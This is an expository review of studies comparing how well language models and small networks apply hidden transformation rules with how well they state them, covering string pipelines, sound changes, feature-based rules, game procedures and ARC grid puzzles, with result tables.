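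A computer could test whether the model's answer gives the same outputs as the original by running both on all of the roughly 25.6 million strings of two to six letters that the easier set's alphabet allows, or on a large random sample. The researchers didn't report such a comparison. Answers that failed it would still be reasonable guesses from five examples.

In an experiment with more examples, the researchers made 240 problems, each with 50 examples and at most five steps. gpt-oss-120b solved 55.4 percent of them, compared with 62.5 percent of the easier set, while the solve rate of the smaller gpt-oss-20b hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to each step affecting a smaller share of the examples (14 percent instead of 31), which makes it harder to spot. But extra examples also rule out lists of steps that fit by luck, which would lower the solve rate too. With only 240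 problems, some of the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that models are biased against steps that interact, and that they fail when a problem requires such steps. In the wrong answers, each of the four interactions was missing in 75 to 80 percent of the cases where the original had it. Feeding was also missing in 72 percent of such cases among correct answers, so its absence does little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Shorter lists also explain part of the pattern, because they have fewer pairs of steps that could interact.

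Models preserve feeding slightly less often than counter-feeding in their answers, the opposite of what one would expect if they shared the preference for feeding in Kiparsky's proposals. They seem to favour steps that don't interact.

The shorter lists are not necessarily simpler in other ways. *PBEBench* measures complexity by counting the letters in all the patterns and replacements. When Naik, Mathur and colleagues counted only correct answers, gpt-oss-120b's had about 2 letters more than the originals on the easier set and 5 more on the harder one. When failures are included, some of them blank, the answers on the easier set average 10.6 letters for GPT-5 and 10.9 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 11.6 for the originals.

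A list can have fewer steps but more letters if its patterns include unnecessary letters. Suppose the rule replaces "gd" with "k", but "gd" appears only after an h in the examples. A model could then write "replace hgd with hk", which fits the examples but leaves the "gd" in "agd" unchanged. The list isn't missing a step, but one of its steps is too narrow. A grader who looks only for dropped, misordered and merged steps would have no category for this error, although running the list on new strings such as "agd" would reveal it.

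### Which interactions make a problem harder

To find out what makes problems hard, the researchers used regressions, which estimate how each feature of a problem affects the chance of success when the others stay the same. Length did the most damage almost everywhere. For gpt-oss-120b on the harder set, each additional step cut the odds of solving a problem in one attempt by about 30 percent. The results for the four interactions do not agree:

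| Model and task | Feeding | Bleeding | Counter-feeding | Counter-bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, easier set | Harder | Harder | No effect | No effect |
| GPT-5, easier set | Harder | Harder | No effect | No effect |
| Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, easier set | Harder | Harder | Harder | Easier |
| gpt-oss-120b, harder set | Harder | Easier | Harder | Slightly harder |
| Reordering given steps | Negligible | Slightly harder | Harder | Slightly harder |

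Bleeding made problems harder for GPT-5 only when there was no counter-bleeding. For QwQ-32B, feeding and bleeding together did less harm than either alone. For Codestral-22B, only length mattered, but the model solved about 1 percent of the problems, so a regression could detect little.

Some of the disagreement may come from the problems rather than the models. An interaction label covers a whole sequence, so a 15-step sequence can be labeled as bleeding because of one pair of steps among 105. That label probably means something quite different for a sequence of two steps. It also applies whether or not the interaction affects any of the examples. These tables are not enough to conclude that GPT-5 handles counter-feeding better than gpt-oss-120b.

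Feeding is the only interaction that made sequences harder to write in all four of those analyses. A plausible reason is that when one step feeds another, the letters that connect them can be absent from both the input and the output, like the a's in the invented problem. The solver then has to guess that those letters existed. Feeding made almost no difference in the reordering task, where the given steps reveal them.

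The same difficulty affects programs that aren't language models. Naik, Mathur and colleagues had AI coding tools read about 100 records of gpt-oss-120b's attempts and write ordinary search programs for the task. The seven resulting programs together solved 84.7 percent of the harder set, compared with 68.4 percent for gpt-oss-120b with 32 attempts. One of them, written by Anthropic's Claude Code, solved these shares of the problems:

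| Interactions in the original | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 92.7% |
| Bleeding only | 47 | 91.5% |
| Counter-feeding only | 64 | 90.6% |
| Counter-bleeding only | 45 | 84.4% |
| Feeding only | 64 | 75.0% |
| All four | 266 | 40.2% |

Sequences with all four interactions tend to be long, and their length must account for much of the drop in the last row. Feeding still stands out among the single interactions. In most of this program's failures, the list got 47 to 49 of the 50 outputs right.

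The o3-mini results on *InductionBench* show the same gap between partial and complete success for rules that apply side by side, so getting a whole description right is hard even when their order doesn't matter.

### Sound changes in real languages

Several of the *PBEBench* researchers had worked on real sound changes before they turned to random letters. In 2024, they showed that language models can find some sound laws from pairs of words. A follow-up, *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (Naik, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), removed the ordering problem. The researchers wrote out sequences of changes leading to Hawaiian, Niue, Samoan, Tongan and Huishu, applied them one law at a time, and kept every intermediate form. For each of the 85 laws, they showed the model only the words immediately before and after that law applied, so no step could obscure the effect of another.

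They mainly studied how to train a model for this. They fine-tuned several copies of a small coding model, each on 2,500 artificial problems, and had each copy write 20 programs per law. The best copy, trained on arbitrary laws applied to invented but pronounceable words, had an average pass rate of 59.1 percent. Copies trained on real laws from a database of the world's languages reached only 39.1 and 50.5 percent. The researchers suspect that real laws are so uniform that a model picks up harmful biases from them. If so, a model may sometimes state a familiar change where the examples show an unfamiliar one, which would look like a wrong step rather than a missing one.

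*PBEBench* includes a test that restores the ordering problem. It has 21 problems, each with 50 pairs of real words, and allows up to 50 steps. With 32 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b solved a third of the problems, the best result among the downloadable models tested. Its edit similarity was 86 percent, so its lists of steps explained most of the changes in the words, but usually not all of them.

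The search programs from *ReaComp* show that scoring by fit can also reward lists with too many steps. The researchers ran them on 3,077 problems from Austronesian languages, half of which had no more than four word pairs. One program found a list that fitted every pair in about 70 percent of the problems, but its lists averaged 26 rules. When the researchers set a limit of roughly one rule for every five word pairs, but always allowed at least two, the program's success rate fell to 30 percent. Some of the compact lists contained changes that linguists recognise, such as b becoming f at the start of words in Amis, a language of Taiwan. Many of the long lists patched individual words, so they would be of little use for predicting how other words had changed.

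## Correct predictions with incomplete stated rules

*PBEBench* measured how well models write a list of steps, but not whether the same models could transform new strings. Other researchers have tested both tasks on the same hidden rule, so they can compare a model's predictions with its description of the rule. Most used rules made of unordered conditions, such as "blue and small", so they could detect missing or added parts in a description, but not parts in the wrong order.

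### Two answers from the same examples

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu tested four models on 48 rules. Each rule labels an item HELP or HURT based on its seven or eight features, each of which is low, medium or high. For example, a rule might label an item HELP only if features 1, 2 and 4 are all low or medium, regardless of the other features. A third of the rules require every condition to hold, a third require at least one, and a third require a minimum number, such as two out of three.

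The models saw 100 or 200 labelled items. The examples fitted only one of the allowed rules in every case with 200 items, and in 47 of the 48 cases with 100. One prompt asked for the label of a new item. A separate prompt asked the model to list the features that matter and the levels each one allows. Half of the new items were HELP and half HURT, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The table shows the range across the four models.

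| Rule requires | Direct predictions correct | Correct when following the stated rule | Whole rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition | 72–83% | 52–63% | 0–6% |
| At least one condition | 69–80% | 50–51% | 0% |
| A minimum number | 67–73% | 51–53% | 0% |

The models predicted fairly well, but most of their stated rules did hardly better than chance. When both were compared on the same questions, the stated rules gave the wrong answer to between 32 and 39 percent of the questions the models had answered correctly. Trouble with following rules explains little of this, because the models labelled 76 to 100 percent of the items correctly when the researchers gave them the correct rule in plain English.

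Models may also predict correctly while stating incomplete rules because an output is easier to guess by luck than a whole rule. Li and colleagues tested this in *MIRAGE* by changing one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50 to 13 percent at stating the rule and from 66 to 15 percent at giving an output. Lucky guesses would not have depended so heavily on the examples.

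They also increased the number of examples and found that models usually gave the right output before they could state the right rule. They take this as evidence that the models don't reason from rules. But even a perfect reasoner would often show the same pattern, because a few examples can determine the output for one input while several rules are still possible. Liu, Wan and Liu calculated that, for their own rules, it takes 7 to 21 examples to determine the output for a typical new item and 14 to 52 to determine the whole rule, depending on the type of rule.

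This objection weakens the *MIRAGE* comparison, where the models usually saw only five examples and the paper did not check that only one rule fitted them. It doesn't apply to the main result of Liu, Wan and Liu, whose models had more than enough examples for both tasks. However, the four models in *Beyond Prediction* are old, all released by early 2025.

### Added conditions and missing ones

The models in *Beyond Prediction* mostly listed irrelevant features rather than omitting conditions. Although instructed to list only the features that mattered, of which there were never more than four, they listed between 6.6 and 7.5 on average, nearly all the features the items had. No statement contained exactly the right set.

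The effect of an added feature depends on the rule. If every condition must hold, adding "feature 6 must be low" makes the rule too strict, but adding "feature 6 must be low, medium or high" changes nothing. That probably explains why 6 percent of Qwen's statements about these rules gave the right label for every item tested, even though none of them listed the right features.

When an item has to meet only one condition, the same addition makes every item HELP. The models also tended to allow too many levels for the relevant features. For this type of rule, between 63 and 96 percent of the incorrect lists of levels contained all the right levels and at least one extra. Someone who followed such a rule would label almost every item HELP and be right about half the time, which matches the 50 to 51 percent in the table.

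An added condition would usually make a pipeline step too narrow, as when "replace gd with k" becomes "replace hgd with hk".

Models can add irrelevant conditions and omit relevant ones in the same description. Liu, Wan and Liu also used MONK-1, a standard test in which three features matter. Qwen listed 4.6 features on average and Gemma listed 5.0, but both missed a third of the relevant ones. Llama listed 1.8 and missed 60 percent of the relevant ones.

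In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 made both kinds of error. It had to learn the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", that applied to some objects but not others. The objects varied in size, colour and shape, and GPT-4 saw them in sets of one to five. For each new set, it stated the rule it had inferred from the earlier sets and then labelled the objects.

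The researchers used 112 rules. In 34 of them, the label depended only on the object's own features. GPT-4 labelled 93 percent of the last quarter of objects correctly for these rules, but only 44 percent of its final statements were right. Some of its final statements show how they went wrong:

| Hidden rule | GPT-4's final rule | Known labels it fits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle and not blue | Green or yellow circle | 100% | Equivalent |
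| Blue or green | Green, or a blue triangle or rectangle | 95% | Misses blue circles |
| Circle and blue | Large and blue | 85% | Drops "circle" and adds "large" |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or rectangle | 70% | Drops "blue" and adds a limit on shape |

The second statement would be hard to catch with spot checks, because it fails only on blue circles.

The other 78 rules compared an object with the rest of its set, as in "the same colour as another object". GPT-4 stated none of them correctly, and none of its final statements mentioned a comparison. It listed features of the objects that had received the label, such as "large circle or medium triangle". The search programs that wrote 26 sound changes for a handful of words also produced a list of special cases instead of a general rule. A model could similarly describe a pipeline by listing what happens to particular strings without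 naming the steps.

### When the model states its rule first

On the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with the rules it stated 96 percent of the time. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated rules and the labels came from the same internal representation.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 wrote its rule and then the labels in a single answer, so it could follow the rule it had just written. When Liu, Wan and Liu asked for predictions and rules in separate prompts, the models often gave predictions that contradicted their stated rules.

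GPT-4 also labelled objects more accurately when it didn't have to state a rule. Its accuracy on the last quarter of objects rose from 93.4 to 98.7 percent for the simpler rules, and from 68.7 to 73.7 percent for the others. With only one run per rule, chance may account for some of the difference. But the results suggest that stating a rule can make a model follow a worse description than whatever it would otherwise have used.

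Even when a language model writes the rule first, it can still predict outputs more accurately than it states rules. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to work out a rule for short strings and then apply it. It got 22 percent of the rules right and 65 percent of the outputs. Some of the wrong rules may have given the right output for that input, and in other cases the model may not have followed the rule it wrote. The scores do not distinguish these cases. The first calls for better test inputs, but in the second the stated rule is a poor account of the model's behaviour.

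### Hints and training

Liu, Wan and Liu also tested the models with prompts that named the relevant features. The models then stated between 19 and 84 percent of the every-condition rules correctly, but still none of the other rules.

The types of rule differ in how much a HELP item reveals. If every condition must hold, every HELP item has an allowed level for each relevant feature, so the model can list the levels it sees. If one condition is enough, an item can be HELP because of one feature and have any level for the rest. A model that listed the levels it saw would then list too many, as the models did.

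When the prompt gave both the features and their levels, the models correctly stated 97 to 100 percent of the rules that require every condition and 81 to 100 percent of the rules that require only one. For both types of rule, the features and levels are the whole answer, so the models only had to copy them from the prompt. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the two pieces of information work well together.

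In a more informative test, the hint included one wrong level for each feature. Whole-rule accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and rule type, and in the twelfth it was already zero. Mistral's accuracy on rules that need one condition dropped from 100 to 16 percent. The examples contradicted the hint, but the models often failed to correct it. Someone who gives a model a partial description of a pipeline and asks for the rest should therefore check that the model hasn't repeated mistakes from that description.

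Asking the models to reason in writing, or to criticise and revise their rule, brought no consistent improvement. Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 rules of the minimum-number type and tested it on 570 new ones:

| Training | Predictions correct | Whole rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and making predictions | 98% | 97% |

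The model trained on both tasks also correctly stated 94 percent of the every-condition rules and 98 percent of the at-least-one rules, although its training included neither type of rule.

The middle row shows the usual gap reversed: after training only on stating rules, the model could describe nearly every rule but predicted no better than chance. The training may have made it somewhat less likely to answer with a label, so the result does not prove that it could not use the rules it wrote. Still, it shows that a model can state a rule correctly without applying it correctly.

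Li and colleagues found a milder version of this with strings. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on their string problems raised its accuracy at stating rules from 21 to 50 percent, but its accuracy at giving outputs only from 32 to 35 percent. The gap between applying a rule and stating it therefore seems to depend on what a model has been trained on. Neither study trained models on rules with ordered steps, so it is unclear whether similar training would teach a model to describe such rules.

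### Inferring an extra action and its place

HERO'S JOURNEY, the set of adventure games by Zheng and colleagues, is closer to pipelines because some of its rules concern the order of actions. To defeat a guardian, a player normally goes to a shop, buys a weapon, goes to the guardian and attacks. In four of the eight tasks, the player must also perform a ritual or drink a potion, either before or after buying the weapon. The guardian's class and role determine which action is needed and when.

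The instructions warn that some requirements are missing, and the player has to infer them from earlier episodes. In one task, the class determines the action and the role determines its position:

| Guardian | Extra action | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger, prophet | Ritual | Before buying |
| Ranger, berserker | Ritual | After buying |
| Merchant, prophet | Potion | Before buying |
| Merchant, berserker | ? | ? |

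The player should infer that the last guardian requires a potion after the purchase. Four unrelated episodes with no pattern make this requirement harder to spot.

In another task, the class and role each add to the number of rituals. In a third, the class determines whether the role controls the action or its position. In the last, the class controls both the action and its position, except that one role always requires the same action in the same place.

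These tasks are in one respect easier than inferring a string pipeline, because the earlier episodes show every action in order, whereas a pair such as "cabd" → "dc" omits the intermediate steps. The model only has to work out when each sequence applies.

Zheng and colleagues scored success by how few attempts the player needed. If there are n possible answers and the player succeeds on attempt t, the score is:

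(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With four possible answers, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.33, on the third 0.11 and on the fourth 0. Failure also scores 0.

A judging model scored each stated rule from 0 to 2. In a check on 99 statements, its agreement with two human raters was 0.84 and 0.79, compared with 0.80 between the raters. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

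The first table gives the action scores for the four procedural tasks. Its last row shows the average score, by the same formula, of a player who tries the possible answers in random order without repeating any.

| Action score | Number of rituals | Action and position | Class decides what role controls | Exception for one role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
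| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Random order | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The second table gives the scores for stating the rule, as a share of the maximum.

| Statement score | Number of rituals | Action and position | Class decides what role controls | Exception for one role |
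|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The other four tasks use similar rules to determine which weapon to buy. Over all eight tasks, people averaged 0.64 for actions and 0.71 for statements, compared with 0.51 and 0.41 for GPT-OSS-120B, the best model. People's lead was much larger for stating the rule than for actions. These figures are rough because only seven people took part, and each played one version of a task.

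Models that stated the rules better generally also acted better. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54 over all combinations of model and task, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both scores. It was 0.72 for the weapon tasks and 0.36 for the procedural ones, where the relationship was not statistically significant. For people it was 0.85.

The procedural scores are an imperfect measure of what the models knew, partly because playing the game is a separate skill. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher on average when it only had to name the extra action and its position than when it had to act. This could help explain why GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for stating the action-and-position rule but only 0.03 for acting on it.

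Second, the published prompt for stating the rule is a question about what determines "which item each entity needs". That wording suits the weapon tasks, but not rules about extra actions. If the researchers also used it for the procedural tasks, it may account for some of the low statement scores.

### Copying and guessing

Several models had action scores well above zero although they could not state the rule at all. Zheng and colleagues think these models may have copied a weapon or a sequence of actions from earlier episodes. Their best evidence comes from a weapon task in which the class determines whether the role controls the weapon's size or its colour. When the researchers varied the number of relevant episodes, success rose and then fell, as did the chance of picking the right weapon at random from those already seen.

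Copying from earlier episodes does not fully explain the models' correct predictions. In a weapon task where the class determines the size and the role determines the colour, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.91 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.93, even though the right answer did not appear in the earlier episodes. Both must have combined information from different episodes, and both also described the rule fairly well, scoring 0.80 and 0.60 respectively. The right answer was also absent from earlier episodes in the action-and-position task, but there the models' action scores were between 0.00 and 0.12, which is consistent with copying.

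The two models also improved on several tasks as the number of episodes approached the minimum needed to identify the rule. Doubling the number beyond that minimum made little difference, so the earlier improvement did not come from having more material to copy.

Guessing is enough to explain the apparent successes on the procedural tasks. Among the models with a statement score of 0.10 or less, the highest action score was Gemini's 0.48 for the number of rituals. Trying the three possible numbers in random order would score 0.42 on average. The group's other scores were all no better than guessing, and many were much worse, so these results give little reason to think the models were following procedural rules they could not state.

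In one of the weapon tasks, a guardian's class determines its weapon, except that one role always requires the same weapon. Gemini scored 0.60 for its predictions on this task, above the 0.36 that random guessing would average, but 0.00 for stating the rule. A player could average 0.67 by copying the weapon of an earlier guardian with either the same class or the same role, then trying the other kind of match if the first fails. One of the two is always right, so the player would score 1 half the time and 0.33 the other half. This doesn't prove that Gemini used such a method, but it shows that the model could have reached its score without knowing that the rule had an exception.

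The *MIRAGE* experiments support the idea that models copy from similar cases. With five examples of a rule on five-part strings, GPT-4o gave the right output 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 63 percent when all the examples were close to the test case and fell to 36 percent when they were all far from it. A test of whether a model can apply a pipeline should therefore include strings that differ substantially from the examples.

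### What human experts leave out

People also give incomplete descriptions of rules they can apply. Loo and colleagues report that participants in an earlier experiment learned the same rules about objects but generally described them much less specifically than their labels suggested.

The best-known evidence on procedures with ordered steps comes from surgical training. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons, then questioned the experts in detail about the operation to find out how much they had left out. Surgical experts may omit half or more of the steps and decisions a procedure requires when they teach it. The usual explanation is that years of practice make the knowledge automatic,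 so experts lose conscious access to it.

A surgeon's instructions resemble a description of a pipeline more closely than a list of features does, because a trainee who misses a step can get the operation wrong. But the cause of the surgeons' omissions may not apply to language models, because the surgeons were describing a skill they had practised for years, while the models had just seen a few examples of an unfamiliar rule. The models in *Beyond Prediction* also tended to add irrelevant parts, which is a different problem from omitting familiar ones.

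Unmentioned steps are also easier to detect in the surgeons, because a video can show what a surgeon did, whereas the output of a model that answers immediately does not show which steps it carried out.

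## Stated rules for grid puzzles

Coloured-grid puzzles also test whether a solver can work out a transformation from a few examples, and many of the transformations have several steps. The best-known set is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after the same hidden transformation, followed by a new grid to transform. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

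A typical multi-step rule would be to find the largest object, move it to the edge of the grid and make it red. The description "move it to the edge and make it red" omits the first step, so it is incomplete unless the grid contains only one object.

People fail to solve many of these puzzles. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles and allowed three attempts at each. On average, people solved 76 percent of the easier half and 64 percent of the harder half.

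### A two-step puzzle with a one-step answer

Suppose the hidden rule gives the grid a quarter turn to the left and then flips it top to bottom. The letters stand for red, green, blue and yellow:

```
Original      After the turn      After the flip
R G           G Y                 R B
B Y           R B                 G Y
```

A single flip along the diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the same result, leaving R and Y in place and swapping G and B. This works for a grid of any size. If the grid has n columns, the turn moves the cell in row i and column j to row n + 1 − j and column i. The flip then moves it to row j and column i, which is where the diagonal flip puts it. "Flip along the diagonal" therefore correctly describes the rule but merges its two steps.

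If the steps are in the wrong order, the result is a flip along the other diagonal, but some examples hide this mistake. A shape that looks the same after a half turn, like the letter S, comes out the same in either order. A shape with matching left and right halves, like the letter A, hides the flip, so "give it a quarter turn to the left" would fit just as well.

### Rules and grids from the same answer

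Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected an output grid and a written rule for each puzzle. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that each focus on one idea, such as "inside and outside", with 480 test grids in all. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the puzzles either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. The researchers compared the models' answers with those from an earlier study in which people worked from images. That study had collected rules only from people who got the grid right.

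The researchers sorted the rules into three classes:

- An *intended* rule uses the idea that the designers had in mind.
- An *unintended* rule works on all the examples but relies on something else.
- An *incorrect* rule fails on at least one example.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person and Claude both stated it. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This rule counted as unintended because it worked on the examples, although it gave the wrong output for the test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the examples.

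This classification requires judgement. When four graders independently classified 192 of the rules, any two of them agreed on 85 percent on average.

The table shows the results when the models could run Python code. Each of the last two columns gives the percentages of intended, unintended and incorrect rules, in that order. The graders could not classify the remaining rules.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Rules given with correct grids | Rules given with wrong grids |
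|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73 / 21 / 6 | 9 / 52 / 36 |
| Claude, text | 55% | 80 / 10 / 9 | 30 / 21 / 36 |
| Gemini, text | 60% | 72 / 20 / 8 | 6 / 25 / 65 |
| o3, images | 29% | 70 / 19 / 11 | 28 / 18 / 46 |
| Claude, images | 7% | 58 / 6 / 33 | 11 / 3 / 71 |
| Gemini, images | 6% | 79 / 4 / 18 | 20 / 6 / 71 |
| People, images | 73% | 74 / 3 / 4 | Not collected |

With text input, about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. The human figure rises to 9 percent if the many rules that graders couldn't classify are left out. With image input, the percentages for Claude's and Gemini's correct grids are rough because each model got only about 30 grids right.

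Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on text puzzles can greatly overstate how well models grasp the intended concepts. But an unintended rule may still accurately describe what the model did, since the model may have used it to produce its grid. Incorrect rules are better evidence of a gap between applying a rule and stating it. With text input, they accompanied only 6 to 9 percent of the models' correct grids, not much more than the 4 or 5 percent for people.

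Many of the wrong grids also came with rules that fitted the examples. In the text version, this was true of 72 of o3's 117 wrong grids, and 61 of those 72 rules were unintended. Across all the text puzzles, o3's rules fitted the examples 86 percent of the time, while its grids were right 76 percent of the time. The figures were 72 and 55 percent for Claude and 68 and 60 percent for Gemini. By this standard, the models were better at stating rules than at applying them. The standard is lenient, however, because a few examples often fit several rules, as in *PBEBench*.

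### How closely the rules matched the models' own grids

The researchers also compared each rule with the grid the same model produced, whether or not the grid was correct. They excluded unclear rules and badly formatted grids.

| Model | Rule matches grid, text | Rule matches grid, images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 94% |

This is some of the strongest evidence against a wide gap between the rules models apply and the rules they state. If the models had usually applied one rule and described another, many of their wrong grids should have contradicted their stated rules. In *Beyond Prediction*, by contrast, the stated rules gave the wrong answer to about a third of the questions the models answered correctly.

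The difference in method may explain part of the contrast. Liu, Wan and Liu used separate prompts, but with the ConceptARC prompt, models had to give the rule and then the grid in one answer. A model could therefore follow the rule it had just written, as GPT-4 could in the experiment by Loo and colleagues, or it could work out the grid during its reasoning and then write a rule to fit it. In either case the rule would match that grid, but a single grid is a weak test, and the rule might not predict what the model would do with another one.

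o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid on about a fifth of the image puzzles. The graders can't have counted all of these as mismatches and still reached 97 percent, so they presumably made allowances when a model had misread the picture. Such errors were common, and included getting the grid size wrong or putting an object slightly out of place.

When the puzzles were presented as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini stated the rule 23.5 percent of the time and produced the right grid 5.8 percent of the time. Scoring only the grids would have missed most of the rules Gemini worked out.

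The models may actually have used some of the odd features that their rules mention. Several rules relied on the digits that stood for colours, including Gemini's rule for sorting the shapes. In a small follow-up with ordinary ARC puzzles, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. The follow-up used a different model and different puzzles, and unfamiliar symbols may lower accuracy for other reasons. Still, the drop suggests that a rule about digits can accurately describe a shortcut the model took.

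Models did not always state the same kind of rule when they tried a puzzle again. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, without Python. All three rules fell into the same class in only 54 to 56 percent of cases, although the overall share of rules in each class stayed about the same. A single answer is therefore not enough to tell whether a model can describe a particular rule.

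The three classes don't show whether a rule leaves out a step or puts steps in the wrong order, and the puzzles mostly involve a single concept. In the published examples, the rules usually go wrong in how they choose what to change. One of o3's unintended rules has the opposite fault to merging, because it takes five steps to extract one copy of a repeating pattern. It removes the background, finds the shortest repeating unit in each row, trims the rows and then does the same from top to bottom. The procedure worked on every example. The researchers have published the rules and their classifications, so others could check them for missing or misordered steps.

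### When a model reproduces only one of two steps

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) studied sequences of steps directly. A program generates 15-by-15 grids and changes the objects in them through a hidden series of operations, such as rotating, flipping, moving or recolouring. The researchers trained small networks on 250,000 before-and-after pairs without naming the operations or indicating which pairs shared a rule. In the test, a network received two to five examples of one rule and had to apply that rule to a new grid.

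The generator is designed to reject any sequence of operations that a shorter one could replace. A separate search found shorter sequences for only 18 of 4,000 accepted puzzles. But the number of steps in a rule depends on which operations are available. The list doesn't include a diagonal flip, for example, so a quarter turn followed by a flip counts as two steps.

One network, Disc-Mono, represents the whole change with a single code. In one puzzle that required a rotation and then a flip, it reproduced the examples exactly, but in the new grid it rotated the object and did not flip it. It may have omitted the flip because it had only 40 codes for puzzles with one object, too few to give every combination of steps its own code. Ambiguous examples are an unlikely explanation, because the generator screens out symmetrical objects that would hide a rotation or a flip.

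The table compares three of the networks on 5,017 two-step puzzles with one object. The last column counts outputs that match what one of the steps would produce on its own.

| Network | How it represents the change | Correct | Matches one step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cont-Mono | One set of continuous values | 15% | 15% |
| Disc-Mono | One code | 62% | 4% |
| NEO | A sequence of codes | 88% | 0.6% |

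About a tenth of Disc-Mono's errors and a twentieth of NEO's match the result of a single step. Baek and colleagues point out that such a match doesn't prove that the network skipped a step internally.

They then gave a network the correct intermediate grids for the examples, so it could infer each step separately. Applying the inferred steps in order gave the right answer in the published cases where inferring the whole change at once had failed. The network could evidently represent both steps but had trouble separating them when given only the first and last grids. These cases were selected, and the intermediate grids gave the network extra information, so the results don't show how often this would help. A similar test with strings would give a model "cabd" → "cbbd" → "cd" → "dc" instead of just "cabd" → "dc".

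None of these networks describes a rule in words. NEO comes closest, because it chooses a sequence of codes and applies them in order, but its codes have no meaning until training gives them one. A researcher has to run a code to find out what it does, and even then its effect can vary. In three demonstrations, NEO rotated an object correctly, but its next code moved the object by 3, 3 and 4 cells when the right distances were 4, 5 and 5. The same code gave the right distances after the researchers turned the intermediate result into a grid and fed it back in. Describing this code as a fixed movement would therefore be correct in some situations and wrong in others.

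The way NEO chooses the length of a sequence during training could also lead it to leave out steps. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), which introduced NEO, gives this score for stopping after k steps:

score = λᵏ × error after k steps

Training keeps the sequence length with the lowest score, and a λ greater than 1 penalizes longer sequences. Suppose λ is 1.2 and a second step would reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.09. One step scores 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.12 and two steps score 1.44 × 0.09 = 0.13, so training keeps only one step. It might therefore omit a flip that changes only a few cells. When solving a test puzzle, NEO avoids this problem where possible by choosing the shortest sequence that reproduces an example exactly.

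Baek and colleagues also tested a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without training it on these grids. Of the 400 first-level puzzles, it solved 68 percent of those with one step and 49 percent of those with more. One multi-step puzzle required mirroring one object and then rotating another by two quarter turns. The model's answer exactly matched the grid after the first step, with the second object unchanged.

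Misplaced objects were more common. In 89 of the 154 wrong answers that were valid grids, the objects had the right shapes and colours but were in the wrong places. The prompt asked only for the grid, so it is unclear whether the model inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. Asking for the rule as well, as Beger and colleagues did, would have helped to distinguish these errors.

### What people leave out when they describe a puzzle

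*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-player game made from 400 ARC puzzles. The describer saw the examples and wrote instructions. The builder saw only the instructions and a new grid, and had to produce the right output. The researchers passed on the instructions only if the describer could solve the new grid too.

Describers applied the rule correctly 75 percent of the time on average. Builders succeeded about 50 percent of the time, even though all their instructions came from describers who had applied the rule correctly. Some builders will have made mistakes with good instructions, so gaps in the descriptions don't explain the whole difference. For 354 of the 400 puzzles, at least one description worked.

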